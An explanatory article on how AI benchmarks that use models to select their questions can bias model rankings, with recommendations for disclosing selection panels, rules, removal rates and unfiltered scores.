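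Readers can also use these results to check whether the scored answers were also used as votes. One of the sets, HarmBench, has 239 requests, all harmful. Since there were no safe requests to flag by mistake, GLM's F1 of 0.762 means that it flagged about 147 of them. If those answers had also been its votes, at least that many requests would have stayed in the set, but only 139 did. The scored answers must have come from a different run.

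| Benchmark | Selecting models | Rule | Share removed | Scores before filtering | Selecting models in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Not named | In outline | Not given for the model filter | No | Not stated |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Named, with versions | Below 70% on each task | Not given | No | Left out of the main table |
| APEX-Accounting | Named | In detail | 160 of 599 tasks kept | No | Two of the three, listed with the rest |
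| Iris Content Guard | Named | In detail | 16.0% of requests, 16.2% of responses | Yes | Both, listed with the rest |

Builders can also rerun the filter with a different model. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates research questions that need several lookups and a calculation, replaced gpt-oss-120b with Llama 4 Maverick. The new filter kept 78.8 percent of the questions the first had kept, so about one in five depended on the choice of model. The rerun doesn't show which models those questions favour.

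*ProactiveBench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, used 22 models from ten families to filter its questions and reports accuracy before and after filtering. It also argues that the filter won't affect future models because they will face the same data. But the same questions can be harder for some models than for others, and a future model has no own-vote penalty because it took no part in the filtering.

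### What Li recommends

Li recommends that builders state which population of questions their benchmark represents, and that anyone who claims one model is better than another name the population and the measure. Builders should describe the selection in enough detail for others to reconstruct it. If models selected the questions, the description should include the panel's size, its members and their model lines, the selection rule, how ties were handled, and each member's result on each item.

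Anyone comparing models should identify those that were on the panel that helped choose the questions, or are related to a model that was, and list their scores separately. They should also say whether the scored answers were used as the panel's votes. Li also asks researchers to keep the data and code needed to check a comparison. They should separately report changes in score, changes in ranking, and reversals too large to be due to chance, because a filter can lower every score without changing which model is better.

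Benchmark builders don't always follow the rule they state. Li checked ten widely used benchmarks built with fixed rules rather than models, and found that five had restrictions their documentation didn't fully describe. One of the five, a test of predicting which papers a new paper cites, included a paper from 2019 only if it had at least six references within the dataset.

### What to report, and why

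A report on a benchmark that used a selecting model should include:

- The selecting models, with their versions and settings. Readers need these to find the models' relatives and successors in the ranking. Ovcharov suggests, tentatively, that the surviving questions carry a signature of the model that selected them.
- The exact rule, including ties. If four of eight models answer a question correctly, MMLU-Pro's rule keeps it, but BigCodeBench-Hard's rule, which requires fewer than half, drops it. The organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam* have described their rule for multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one version, the models had to do worse on average than guessing. In the other, which Phan and colleagues give in an appendix, one model could be right. With four models and five options, one correct answer gives an average of 25 percent, above the 20 percent expected from guessing,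 so the question fails the first rule and passes the second.
- The number of attempts per item. Readers need this to judge how much of a later rise could be luck.
- The share of items discarded at each step. The less a filter discards, the more the kept set shows about the whole pool. If it discards only 5 percent of the candidates, a model that scores 50 percent on the rest must score between 47.5 and 52.5 percent on the pool. Builders should count rewritten questions separately, because this calculation doesn't cover them.
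- Whether the scored answers are the ones that voted. Li's proof about a model's own vote applies only if they are.
- Whether annotators were blind to the model's answer, the old key and the reason for the recheck. If they weren't, the key may have moved towards the model.
- Every model's score before filtering, or on a random companion set. This is the most direct evidence of the size of the bias. Comparing the selecting models' families with outside models, as Liu and colleagues did for *JMedEthicBench*, is a weaker substitute.
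- A mark in the ranking next to each selecting model and its relatives, so that readers can see which scores need extra care.

Most of these disclosures take little work, because builders already have the information once they have run the filter. The main extra work is running the other models on the discarded items. Builders of private tests can publish each model's results under item numbers without revealing the questions. Developers that don't want to name unreleased models can still say whether each ranked model helped with the selection, descends from one that did, or has no known connection.

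### Why a caveat isn't enough

A caveat in the text easily gets separated from the scores. In the FrontierScience announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-5.2's results near the top and again in the results section, but mentions the bias only in a parenthesis about how experts created the tasks. The abstract by Wang and colleagues repeats the scores without the caveat, and their list of limitations omits it too. Where they mention it, they call the test "biased", without the qualifier "somewhat".

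The other reports also separate the warning from the scores. Benchek and colleagues put the top scores in the abstract and the warning in the limitations section. Ovalle and colleagues explain in an appendix that the filtered results depend on two of the compared models. Anyone who copies scores from these abstracts into a leaderboard or news article omits the warning.

Even people who read the FrontierScience caveat can't correct for the bias, because they don't know its size. They may also overcorrect. Someone who assumes GPT-5.2 was one of the internal models will conclude that its true lead is larger than one point, which OpenAI has given no evidence for. A mark beside the model's name and its unfiltered score in a separate column would work better than the caveat, because both would be in the row that people copy.

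Builders still need to explain the mark. When they know the direction of the bias, they could write:

> We used answers from eight models, including Model A, to drop questions that more than four of them got right. Model A's score counts those same answers, so using them to select questions may have lowered its score but can't have raised it. Model A scored 71 percent on all 1,000 candidate questions and 48 percent on the 400 we kept.

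When they don't know the direction, they could write:

> Model B did not help choose the questions, but it is the successor to Model A. We have not measured whether the selection helped or hurt Model B compared with other models, so its one-point lead over Model C is not evidence that it is better.
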